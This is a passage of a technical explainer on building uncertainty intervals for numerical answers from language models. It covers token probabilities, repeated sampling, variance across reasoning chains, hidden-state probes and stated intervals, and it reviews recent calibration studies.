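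The second row is marked "apparently" because OpenAI's guide lists these three models as allowing reasoning to be off, but doesn't confirm that a request for log probabilities will then work. Problems with the previous generation are a reason to test it. In spring 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the probability of the token they had written when reasoning was off. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but produced server errors on the other two. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Without alternatives, a user whose model writes 3 gets P(3) but not P(2) or P(5), which isn't enough to compute an interval.

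*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. By April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that requests that had worked before now returned an error.

Anthropic runs an interface to Claude that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it silently ignores most unsupported fields, and the Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists log probabilities among the ignored fields. A program ported from OpenAI that requests log probabilities would therefore receive a normal answer without the probabilities or an error message.

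### Probabilities after written reasoning

For a model that reasons before it answers, the output distribution is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write. If r stands for one such chain, the probability of an answer y is

P(y) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(y | r)

Reading the digits after a single chain gives P(y | r) for that chain alone. The variance of the answers shows what this leaves out:

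variance of all answers = average variance within a chain + variance of the chains' mean answers

Suppose half of a model's chains of thought conclude that the answer is 35 and half conclude 45. After each chain, the model assigns 98% probability to the number that the chain reached and 1% to each neighbouring number. The variance is 0.02 within a chain and 25 between chains, so the standard deviation is 0.14 after one chain and 5.0 overall. A 90% interval computed after a chain that concludes 35 runs from 35 to 35, and it contains only 49% of the answers that the model would give if asked many times.

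Because the second term can't be negative, the variance given one chain is on average no larger than the variance of the full output distribution. It will usually be much smaller, since the model tends to state its result at the end of the chain. The digit probabilities then mostly measure how reliably the model copies a number it has just written.

Averaging the digit distributions from many reasoning chains would restore the missing spread. But each chain also produces a sampled answer, and those answers are enough to build an interval without token probabilities. Turning reasoning off, where the model allows it, takes less compute. The interval then describes the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may be worse, so it would be a mistake to attach that interval to a number the model produced after reasoning.

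### Tests against known distributions

Some prompts imply how probable each answer should be. For example, a model that has read "98 blue and 99 red marbles" should give each colour about 50% when it completes "she drew a marble of the colour…". In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) built about 200,000 such problems and measured the token probabilities of 12 models on them. In the marble example, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave red 99.7%.

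The score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so zero is perfect. On the marble problems, GPT-4o scored 0.40. Always giving 100% to the more numerous colour would have scored 0.47, and always giving it 70% would have scored 0.15, better than every model tested. For some pairs of colours, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on whichever colour came first, regardless of how many marbles there were of each.

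In another set of problems, closer to predicting quantities, the models had to give a whole number drawn uniformly from a short range, such as 2 to 4. The correct distribution had an average entropy of 2.27 bits, the same as an even choice among about five numbers. GPT-4 Turbo's entropy was 1.54 bits lower, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than two numbers. Eleven of the 12 models spread their probability too narrowly.

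Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to be a large part of the cause. In the eight open models that Lovering and colleagues could test before and after tuning, it reduced entropy on the number problems by an average of 1.19 bits. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the effect by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. For OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, the distance rose at each stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Extra training on non-instruction text did not have this effect in another family, Qwen2.5. The distance was 0.20 for the original model, 0.17 for the version with that extra training, and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

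Jang and colleagues also show why changing the temperature won't fix such a distribution. On some tasks, the log probabilities of GPT-4o's two most likely options differed by as much as 14 nats, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Temperature divides this gap, so reaching a 70–30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. Telling the model to reason step by step reduced the average distance only from 0.52 to 0.43. Asking it to write out the whole distribution reduced the distance to 0.03, but the prompts in these tasks already specified the distribution, so the model had little more to do than repeat it.

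The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier. Most tests of newer commercial models have to count answers because the token probabilities are hidden. When a model answers without reasoning at temperature 1, the token probabilities determine how often each answer appears, so the counts test them indirectly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 failed the statistical test on every distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures and showed that the favoured answer changed with the order of the options. The problem evidently persists in newer models, although these results can't show how much of it lies in the final token probabilities and how much in any reasoning before them.

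A factual question differs from a draw of marbles because the right spread depends on what the model has learned about the answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a token probability concerns which token comes next, and that even perfect calibration on that event implies nothing about whether a statement is true. Failing the marble test therefore shows that instruction tuning can concentrate the probabilities for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, but it doesn't prove that the model's intervals for facts are too narrow.

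This makes an open model's base version, from before instruction tuning, worth trying. Base models often continue a prompt with something other than an answer. In the marble problems, they gave the two colours only 30% to 54% of their probability, but this was much less of an obstacle in the number problems, where valid numbers received 82% to 96%. Testing both versions with the same prompts on questions with known answers would show whether the wider distribution also contains the true value more often.

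## Building an interval from repeated samples

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask it the same question many times and build an interval from the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the temperature and a rule for reading a number out of a reply.
2. Send the prompt N times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
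3. Extract one number from each reply, and count the replies that contain none.
4. Sort the numbers and take the bounds from the two ends of the list.

Suppose a user asks for the length of a small country's railways in kilometres and gets these 19 answers:

310, 340, 350, 350, 360, 380, 400, 400, 400, 410, 420, 420, 450, 450, 480, 500, 500, 560, 4,000

The median is 410, and the interval from the smallest answer to the largest is 310 to 4,000. The interval's nominal level depends on the number of samples.

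### How the number of samples limits the nominal level

Imagine that the true value behaved like one more draw from the model. Together with the N samples, there would be N + 1 values, and the true value would be equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. It would be the smallest with probability 1/(N + 1) and the largest with the same probability, so

P(the range of N samples contains the true value) = 1 − 2/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

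The interval between the j-th smallest and the j-th largest of N sampled answers has a level of 1 − 2j/(N + 1). With 19 samples, the interval from the smallest answer to the largest has a level of 18/20, or 90%. A 95% interval needs at least 39 samples. With more samples than the minimum for a given level, the bounds can move inwards from the smallest and largest answers.

| Samples | Bounds for 90% | Bounds for 95% | Bounds for 99% |
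|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | smallest and largest | not possible | not possible |
| 39 | 2nd from each end | smallest and largest | not possible |
| 199 | 10th from each end | 5th from each end | smallest and largest |

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) draw 32 answers to each test question. An interval spanning all 32 would have a level of 94%, just short of 95%. The shortfall doesn't affect their main use of the answers, which is to average them into a single prediction.

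Standard software often gives narrower bounds than the table. By default, the Python library NumPy places the 5% quantile of 20 samples between the smallest and the second-smallest. If a model's answers are spread evenly over a range, the resulting "90%" interval contains a new answer only 81% of the time, and using 100 samples raises this only to 88%. Counting positions from the ends of the sorted list avoids this error.

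The levels in the table are averages over many questions. The range of 19 samples holds 90% of the output distribution on average, but for about one question in twelve it holds less than 80%. The share held by a 90% interval has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points with 19 samples and 2.1 with 199. A few samples per question are therefore enough to estimate a method's average coverage, but a decision that depends on a single interval needs more.

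### Why the true value is rarely just another sample

The formula assumes that the model's answers miss the true value in the same way as they miss each other. For a question with true value t, the answers' average squared error has two parts:

average of (answer − t)² = variance of the answers + (mean answer − t)²

Repeated sampling measures only the variance.

Suppose that a model's answers to each question follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Suppose also that, across questions, the centre of the answers misses the true value by a normally distributed error with standard deviation b. Coverage then depends only on the ratio of the two:

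| Typical error of the centre | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| b = s/2 | above 99% |
| b = s | 90% |
| b = 2s | 59% |
| b = 3s | 42% |

The true value behaves like one more sample only when b equals s. Ordinary training does little to make them equal. Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities. Park and colleagues point out that training with a reward based on squared error can narrow the answers further, because it penalizes any variation between samples. The samples also all come from the same network, so they can share its mistakes.

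### Choices that change the interval

Temperature 1 is the natural setting to start with, because the samples then follow the model's own probabilities. In tests on simple mathematical functions, Requeima and colleagues found their results "surprisingly insensitive" to temperature. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that temperature noticeably changed coverage for only one of three models that graded texts. However, that study corrected its intervals using examples with known scores, which would offset much of any effect temperature had.

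Epstein and colleagues describe a way to choose the temperature from data. The user builds sampled intervals for questions with known answers at, for example, seven temperatures from 0.2 to 1.5, then picks the temperature with the lowest average interval score plus a penalty for undercoverage. They didn't run the procedure because it would require 350,000 answers, with 100 samples for each of their 500 training questions at each of the seven temperatures. The procedure also can't identify the questions where the model is confidently wrong, because it sets one temperature for all questions. It can't be used with some current commercial models, which fix the temperature.

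**Cutting off unlikely tokens.** Many interfaces have a top-p setting, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the lighthouse example, the first digit is 4 with probability 0.92 and 5 with probability 0.08. At a top-p of 0.9, the software would never draw a 5, and the upper bound would fall from 50 to 43 or lower. The cut applies at every token, so a setting of 0.95 can remove up to 14% of the probability over three digits. An interval depends on the tails, so top-p should be 1 wherever the interface allows it.

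**Replies without a usable number.** Requeima and colleagues keep sampling until they have the required number of numerical answers. This is practical, but it hides how often the model failed to answer. If a model declines a question in six replies out of ten, the remaining four may agree closely and give a narrow interval, so the share of failures should be reported with the interval. A stricter rule can distort the test set. For Llama-2, Piskorz and colleagues excluded every series with even one invalid sample out of 100. If 1% of replies failed at random, this rule would remove 63% of the questions. The parsing rule also needs to cover replies such as "between 300 and 500", since always taking the first number would bias the interval downwards.

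**Outliers.** In the railway example, the answer of 4,000 may have an extra zero. Such answers distort quantiles less than they distort a mean and standard deviation. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations runs from about −1,050 to 2,250 kilometres, which includes negative lengths. But with 19 samples, the outlier is still the upper bound of the 90% interval. With 39, the interval leaves out one extreme answer at each end. Deleting answers just because they are far from the rest narrows the interval without justification. Removing the smallest and largest of 19 answers lowers the interval's level from 90% to 80%. Excluding an answer for a reason visible in the reply, such as the wrong unit, is reasonable if the same rule applies to all replies.

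A prompt's wording and layout can shift all the answers together. Requeima and colleagues gave models example points from a curve and asked for the value at a new position. Predictions were better when the prompt listed the examples by their distance from that position than when it listed them in random order. Repeating one prompt can't reveal this variation, so it makes sense to spread the samples over several wordings.

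*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models predict the performance of algorithms, averages the ranges from three wordings before checking coverage. This prevents researchers from picking the most favourable wording, but it can hide disagreement. If one wording gives 40 to 50 and another gives 60 to 70, the averaged range is 50 to 60, which is the gap between them. Pooling the samples and taking quantiles of the whole set would give an interval from about 40 to 70.

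Samples from several models can be pooled in the same way. The pooled interval then reflects the disagreement between models, but not the mistakes they share. One poor model can greatly shift the interval. Suppose five models each contribute a fifth of the samples and one always answers far too high. Its answers make up the top 20% of the pool, and only 5% of the pool lies above the upper bound of a 90% interval, so the bound falls among that model's answers.

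### Sampling whole chains of reasoning

The formula that divides the variance of a model's answers into a part within chains of reasoning and a part between them is an instance of the law of total variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, proves the law by splitting the deviation of an answer Y from the overall mean into two parts. With R for the chain of reasoning, the split is

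Y − E[Y] = (Y − E[Y | R]) + (E[Y | R] − E[Y])

Squaring this and averaging gives the sum of the two variances. The cross term is zero because, for any given chain, the deviations from that chain's mean average to zero.

Digit probabilities read after one chain miss the variance between chains, but a sample that includes its own newly written chain reflects both parts.

Entropy can also measure this difference. Epstein and colleagues define a "tunnel index" as the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy after a single chain. In the earlier example, where half the chains concluded 35 and half 45, the full distribution has an entropy of 1.16 bits and the distribution after one chain has 0.16. The index is therefore 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about which of the two conclusions a chain will reach. Epstein and colleagues argue that a model's stated uncertainty should reflect the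 average over runs, because otherwise a narrow interval from any one run could always be defended as the model's belief in that run.

Drawing several answers after each chain takes little extra compute, because the software can reuse the reasoning. But 50 answers from five chains are less informative than 50 answers from separate chains. If the answers after each chain are nearly identical, their range is about as informative as the range of five samples. It would contain the answer from a new chain with probability 4/6, or 67%, compared with 96% for 50 separate chains. The nominal level should therefore depend on the number of chains.

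Several answers per chain are useful for finding out where the variance comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses repeated answers to separate the differences between test questions from the randomness of the model's sampling. The same arithmetic works for chains. With k answers per chain,

variance between chains = variance of the chain averages − (average variance within a chain)/k

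Suppose there are ten chains with five answers each, the chain averages have a variance of 26, and the average variance within a chain is 5. The variance between chains is then 26 − 5/5 = 25, five times the variance within them. *ODAR* (2026), a paper on allocating computing effort to questions, assumes that differences between reasoning paths dominate in rigorous reasoning tasks. It decomposes the variance of an answer's log probability rather than its numerical value, so it is worth using this calculation to check whether the assumption holds for numerical answers.

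*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty about a question before any reasoning, usually estimated from several answers, from the reliability of one answer given the reasoning that led to it. That reliability can help a user decide whether to trust the answer, but an interval for the quantity itself needs the uncertainty before any reasoning. Estimating it can take many tokens, such as 195,000 for a 95% interval from 39 chains of 5,000 tokens each.

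### From digit strings to LLM Processes

The approach grew out of forecasting. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used language models to predict a series of numbers by continuing it as text. Their method, LLMTime, rescales the series, fixes the number of decimals and removes the decimal points. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, it also puts a space between digits so each becomes a separate token. With two decimals, 0.12 followed by 1.23 becomes "1 2 , 1 2 3". The model continues the string about 20 times, and the forecast consists of the median and quantiles of the samples at each future step.

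On eight public time series, LLMTime with GPT-3 or Llama-2 70B had better overall likelihood and CRPS than the methods it was compared with, including some trained on those series. GPT-4 had a clearly worse CRPS than GPT-3, and the chat versions of Llama-2 generally forecast worse than their base versions. Gruver and colleagues attribute GPT-4's result partly to how it splits numbers into tokens and partly to training on human feedback, so comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't separate the two effects. Tokenization can't explain the Llama-2 difference, because the chat and base versions share a tokenizer.

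Requeima and colleagues extended the idea from regular time series to predictions at any point, guided by text as well as numbers. They call the resulting distributions LLM Processes. For example, if the prompt states that the numbers are daily temperatures in Montreal in January, the model places about half of its predictions below zero. They keep numbers on their original scale because rescaling a price or a temperature removes information the model could use. On daily temperatures in London, recorded after the models' release, their method had lower errors and better likelihood than LLMTime when both used Llama-2 7B.

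They also compare having the model predict several values separately with letting it see its earlier predictions when it makes the next one. The second method gave better likelihoods. It also matters for intervals around totals, because separate samples don't capture whether the values rise and fall together. Suppose sales on each of 30 days have a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of the monthly total is about 55 if the days are independent, but 300 if they all rise and fall together.

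For single values, histograms of 1,000 samples at each point looked similar to the distributions computed from token probabilities. This supports using samples in place of token probabilities when a model answers directly, although the comparison doesn't test either against the true values.

Requeima and colleagues describe the uncertainties of LLM Processes as well calibrated. Their evidence is a comparison with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for fitting curves with uncertainty. Using Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, LLM Processes had better likelihood on 10 of 12 functions and equal or lower error on eight. However, better likelihood than a Gaussian process doesn't show that 95% intervals contain 95% of true values.

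### Coverage of true values in recent studies

Most recent coverage figures are for other kinds of interval, and the two studies described here don't measure how often a range of sampled answers from a current chatbot contains the true value. Epstein and colleagues define an interval from repeated samples, but their coverage results are for stated intervals and token probabilities. Qin and Andriushchenko also test stated intervals. In their forecasting benchmark, the 90% intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time.

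The closest comparison is with models built for time series, which learn from large collections of numerical data. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that one such model's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%. Other models do less well. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 55 datasets or variants of them, and gives an example in which 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes before correction and 91% afterwards. The $t_0$ results show that a model trained on numerical data can come close to its nominal level on new series, but they are not evidence that a general language model's samples will do the same for facts or forecasts written in words.

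A user can test sampled intervals on questions with known answers. Counting misses above and below the interval separately helps, because the total can hide a consistent error. *$t_0$* notes that an interval can reach its nominal coverage even when both bounds are off in the same direction. For example, if 1% of true values fall below a 90% interval and 9% fall above it, the coverage is right, but the upper bound is too low for someone planning for high demand.

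### Predicting the spread without sampling

Piskorz and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states to predict what the samples would look like. One part of the probe estimates the probability of each order of magnitude, and another predicts the leading value for each, such as 4.2 for 4,200. The probe multiplies each value by its power of ten and averages the results for the three most probable orders of magnitude, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it gives 70% to the hundreds, with a value of 9.0, and 30% to the thousands, with a value of 1.1, it predicts 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 1,100 = 960. To predict an interval, the probe uses a separate pair of these parts for each of seven quantiles.

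Even where the series stayed between −1 and 1, the split reduced the mean squared error of single predictions by 33% to 42% compared with an ordinary network trained on the same hidden states.

On synthetic series, where the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of Llama-2-7B's own samples, its 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53%. For another open model, Phi-3.5-mini, the 90% intervals contained between 87% and 89%. Coverage fell as the test series became less similar to the training data:

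| Training data for the probe | Share of the model's samples inside 90% intervals on real series |
|---|---|
| Real series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real series from other datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that differences in scale cause much of this fall. The sampled values for the real series ranged from thousandths to tens of trillions, while the synthetic series stayed within 10,000. A probe trained on the synthetic data has no category for larger orders of magnitude.

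Individual bounds can have sizeable errors even when average coverage is good. On the synthetic series between −1 and 1, the predicted median differed from the sampled median by 0.05 on average, while the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles differed from the sampled ones by an average of 0.40. Some of the difference is noise, because 100 samples give only rough estimates of the outer quantiles. A user who needs an accurate bound for one series should still check it by sampling.

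The probe's main advantage is speed. It took 0.034 seconds per series, including the pass through the language model. Generating one sample took 1.59 seconds, and generating 100 took only 3.28 seconds because the software produces them in parallel. Preparing a probe meant spending up to 10 hours generating samples for one group of synthetic series and up to 4 hours training. On similar hardware, a probe that took 14 hours to prepare would save time overall after about 15,500 series, compared with drawing 100 samples for each. For a few hundred questions, sampling is simpler and faster overall.

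The probe was trained on samples that the models generated directly after each series, without a chain of reasoning. It is a separate and probably harder question whether a probe could also use hidden states to predict, before any reasoning is written, how much the conclusions of many chains would vary.

All the percentages for the probe measure how often its intervals contain the model's own samples, not the true values. If the 90% intervals built from a model's samples contain the true value for only 60% of questions, a perfect probe would reproduce those intervals, and their 60% coverage, in a fraction of the time. To predict the true values instead, the probe would have to be trained on true outcomes rather than samples.

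## Asking the model to state its interval

A user can ask a model for an interval in a single request, but has to choose the form of the answer, whether to specify a confidence level, and what information to include with the question.

### The form of the answer

The shortest way to request an interval is to ask for two bounds, usually with a best estimate. Hobor and colleagues ask for a value, a lower bound and an upper bound, while Qin and Andriushchenko ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The answer is easy to score, but it gives an interval at only one confidence level. A user who later wants an interval at another level, such as 50%, has to ask again or assume a shape for the distribution.

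A set of quantiles gives more information than a single interval. Renda and colleagues' prompt asks for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The outer pair forms a 90% interval and the inner pair a 50% interval, so each question tests coverage at two levels. The bounds can also lie at different distances from the median. In one of the prompt's examples, the average home price in a metropolitan area, the quantiles are 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680 thousand dollars, so the 95% quantile is almost twice as far from the median as the 5% quantile. Software should check that the five numbers are in ascending order, because the model may not write them that way.

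The model can also name a type of distribution and give its parameters. Renda and colleagues had models choose among the normal distribution, the lognormal (for positive, lopsided quantities such as prices) and the beta (for shares between 0 and 1). The parameters give an interval at any level. For example, the 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ for a normal distribution and exp(μ ± 1.645σ) for a lognormal.

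Lognormal parameters are easy to get wrong, because μ and σ describe the logarithm of the quantity. If the median is 30 dollars, μ should be ln 30, or about 3.4. A model that writes 30 instead has put the median at about ten trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues warn against this at length in their prompt. They also tried asking for a mean m and a standard deviation s in ordinary units, which the user can convert:

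σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Suppose a model estimates that small businesses in a region have an average revenue of 250 thousand dollars, with a standard deviation of 150 thousand. The 90% interval runs from 86 to 534 thousand dollars if the model chooses a lognormal distribution, and from 3 to 497 thousand if it chooses a normal distribution.

Parameters also show how much evidence the model's confidence implies. A share of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points corresponds to a beta distribution with parameters 57 and 38. Someone who started with no opinion could reach that distribution by surveying 93 people. If the model has no such evidence, its interval is probably too narrow.

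The prompt should make clear which kind of spread the model should give. The average height of men in a country may be uncertain by 2.5 cm, while individual men differ by about 7 cm. A model that gave the spread of individuals would produce a 90% interval of ±11.5 cm for the average instead of ±4.1 cm. Renda and colleagues therefore state in their prompts that the uncertainty concerns the population figure, not the variation between people.

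A comparison of the three forms (parameters, quantiles, and mean with standard deviation) on GPT-4o and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, found no important difference in accuracy or calibration. Users of newer models can reasonably choose the form that fits their purpose, though they can quickly compare the forms on questions with known answers.

*LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, asks the model only for the centre of the interval. A fixed table assigns the standard deviation according to the type of evidence behind the estimate, so the interval is only as good as the table, and its spread doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When the method has a data-based prior, it also discards any estimate more than four of the prior's standard deviations from the prior's centre, because such answers usually come from a wrong unit, an outdated figure or a confused reference.

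### Naming the level

Models sometimes give a range without being asked. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it answered 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Such a range has no stated probability of containing the true value, so coverage can't be used to judge whether it is too narrow.

In their forecasting benchmark, they compared a prompt that asks for a 90% interval with one that leaves the level open:

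| Model | Coverage, 90% named | Coverage, no level | Log interval score, 90% named | Log interval score, no level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 67.0% | 7.0 | 10.7 |

With about a thousand questions, a gap of 7 points is roughly 3.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The scores exaggerate the benefit of naming the level if they apply the 90% penalty to both prompts, because a range given without a stated level may represent a 70% interval. Naming the level is still better, since it adds only a few words to the prompt and makes the interval testable.

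Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%. The models widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, and coverage fell further short of the requested level.

The interval scores also suggest that GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.5's intervals at the lower levels were much too narrow. If a forecaster is well calibrated, its expected score equals the distance between the average of the values above the upper bound and the average of those below the lower bound. That distance grows with the level, so the score should get worse as the level rises, but both models' scores improved.

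A user could ask the model for a 95% interval and treat it as a 90% interval. This recovers some coverage, but Epstein and colleagues found that even the stated 99% intervals of small commercial models can contain the true value far less than 90% of the time.

### Statistics that no publication contains

Renda and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 178 averages, each taken over data filtered on up to three random conditions. Of these averages, 74 came from NHANES (a US health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a database of company funding), and 43 from Glassdoor job listings.

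They compared each model's distribution with the conclusion someone could draw from five randomly chosen records, such as five patients, with no prior opinion. The table gives the share of statistics for which o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from a given number of records:

| Records | Glassdoor | PitchBook | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
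| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's distribution is about as informative as five records, but this varies by subject. For o4-mini, the equivalent is more than ten records for patients and fewer than five for job listings. The PitchBook column may be flat because company funding is so skewed that a sample of thirty companies will often miss the few heavily funded ones that dominate the average.

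Even a weak estimate can help when combined with a little data. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with 30 records, the result beat an estimate from the same records alone on 82% of PitchBook statistics, 71% of Glassdoor statistics and 50% of NHANES statistics.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports more mixed results for regressions fitted to 20 data points. Compared with the best prior centred on zero, a language model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% on one dataset and raised it by 25% on another. The resulting 90% intervals contained 60% to 81% of the outcomes across eight benchmarks.

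The width of a model's distribution was a poor guide to how accurate its estimates were. Renda and colleagues found that the estimates with the largest stated uncertainty also had the largest errors in the health statistics, but not reliably in the other two domains. A user with a list of estimates about company funding therefore can't pick out the trustworthy ones by choosing the narrowest intervals.

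The models also tended to guess too high. The true value should fall in the lowest quarter of a well-calibrated distribution 25% of the time, but it fell there more often for every model family. The stated spread was too small for PitchBook and NHANES, and somewhat too large for Glassdoor.

Hobor and colleagues used a similar approach for bounds. They took 100 questions each from an international personality survey, NHANES, Glassdoor, and NCD-RisC, a collection of national health statistics. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. They put the 400 questions to eleven models, mostly from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran the nine models that could reason before answering at up to three levels of effort.

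The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. Larger models did better, with 42.6% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models that didn't reason were about as overconfident as the others, so written reasoning can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. A correction based on questions with known answers brought coverage close to 95% for most groups.

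On the NHANES questions about percentages, the models' median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. The models seem to default to low figures when they don't know how common a health condition is. Hobor and colleagues support this by comparing the models with a rule that always answers 50%. The models beat the rule on 97.5% of questions where the true share was below 20%, but only on 57.8% of those where it was above 50%. The gap between the medians is better evidence, because part of the difference in these success rates arises from the rule being at least 30 points off in the first group and sometimes very close in the second.

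### Quantities from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark consists of 1,000 forecasting questions about numbers in the news. An automated pipeline wrote the questions and extracted the answers. In the main test, models could run several searches over about 320,000 articles before giving a 90% interval. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

None of the 11 models reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). The open models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 were lowest, at 62.7% and 61.5%.

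The interval score changes some of these rankings. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 74.6% of the answers, less than one percentage point below GPT-5.4's, but its score was clearly better. The difference in coverage could easily be due to chance in a test of this size, so the score is the better reason to choose between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but contained only 68.0% of the answers, so they were often in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

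Coverage was lowest for values above 100,000, where several models' intervals contained the true value less than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro's average log interval score in this group was 23.7. At the 90% level, missing by a factor of three adds 20 × ln 3, or about 22, to an interval's score, so nearly every interval could have missed by about that much. A few unit errors could also produce this average. Answering in millions when the question asks for single units adds 20 × ln 1,000,000, or about 276, so one such answer in twelve would raise the average by 23. Inspecting the largest misses would show which explanation is right.

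Fractions between 0 and 1 also had high scores for several models. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that rates and percentages require a different kind of reasoning. The logarithm may also contribute, since an estimate of 2% is off by a factor of two when the true value is 1%.

They also report that all the models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, and take this as a sign of some awareness of uncertainty. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they divide both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value therefore raises both ratios, which would produce an upward trend even if the widths were unrelated to difficulty.

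### Why coverage differs so much between the two 2026 studies

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals contained the true value for 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals did so for between 65% and 73% of the news quantities. Because the model was the same, the difference in coverage comes from the questions and how the researchers asked them.

The news questions are easier, and some require little forecasting. One asks how many deaths in the Air India Flight 171 crash had been confirmed by October 2025, but the crash happened in June and the death toll was widely reported within weeks. Another asks how much annual climate finance developed countries have promised by 2035, which they had agreed in November 2024. A model that remembers or finds such a figure needs only a narrow interval around it. The population statistics, by contrast, come from raw data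 and aren't printed in any report, so a model has to estimate them from related facts.

The prompts also differ. Qin and Andriushchenko tell the model that it is a calibrated forecaster, supply background, and recommend wide intervals if a search finds nothing relevant. Hobor and colleagues ask for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In published surveys, that phrase normally refers to sampling error, which for a share of 20% among 500 respondents gives a range of 16.5% to 23.5%. A model that imitates published tables would write a range of about this width, even when its own estimate is much less certain. Neither study tests this explanation, but asking the same questions without the phrase would be an easy test.

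Errors in the true values explain little of the gap. Even for a share of 20% from 500 respondents, the survey's standard error is about 9% of the value, compared with median errors of about 23% for Opus 4.5 and 90% for Haiku 4.5. An automated pipeline can extract the wrong number for a news answer, but such mistakes would lower coverage in the news study, where coverage was higher.

Refusals can't explain the difference in coverage either, because they should raise measured coverage, and the study by Hobor and colleagues found the lower figures despite many refusals. Opus 4.5 left less than 2% of the questions unanswered. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report refusals. Some of their percentages, such as 65.36%, are impossible with exactly 1,000 answers, so they either excluded some replies or averaged several runs.

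**Reasoning effort.** The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether more reasoning helps. Three models appear in both comparisons:

| Model | Coverage of news quantities at low, medium and high effort | Median error on population statistics | Unusable replies on population statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 69.7%, 72.6% | 23.6%, 22.9%, 22.9% | 1.8%, 1.5%, 1.8% |
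| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 71.4%, 72.7% | 79.6%, 88.6%, 82.4% | 11.5%, 11.5%, 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, not available, 65.0% | 15.9%, not available, 20.9% | 21.5%, not available, 0% |

On the news questions, there is good evidence that higher effort helps for only one of the four models, Opus 4.5, which improved by 7 points. The other two models that Hobor and colleagues tested changed by less than 3 points, which could be chance because the standard error of the difference is about 2. GPT-5.1, which they didn't test, went from 77.1% to 78.4% and then to 76.0%, which could also be chance.

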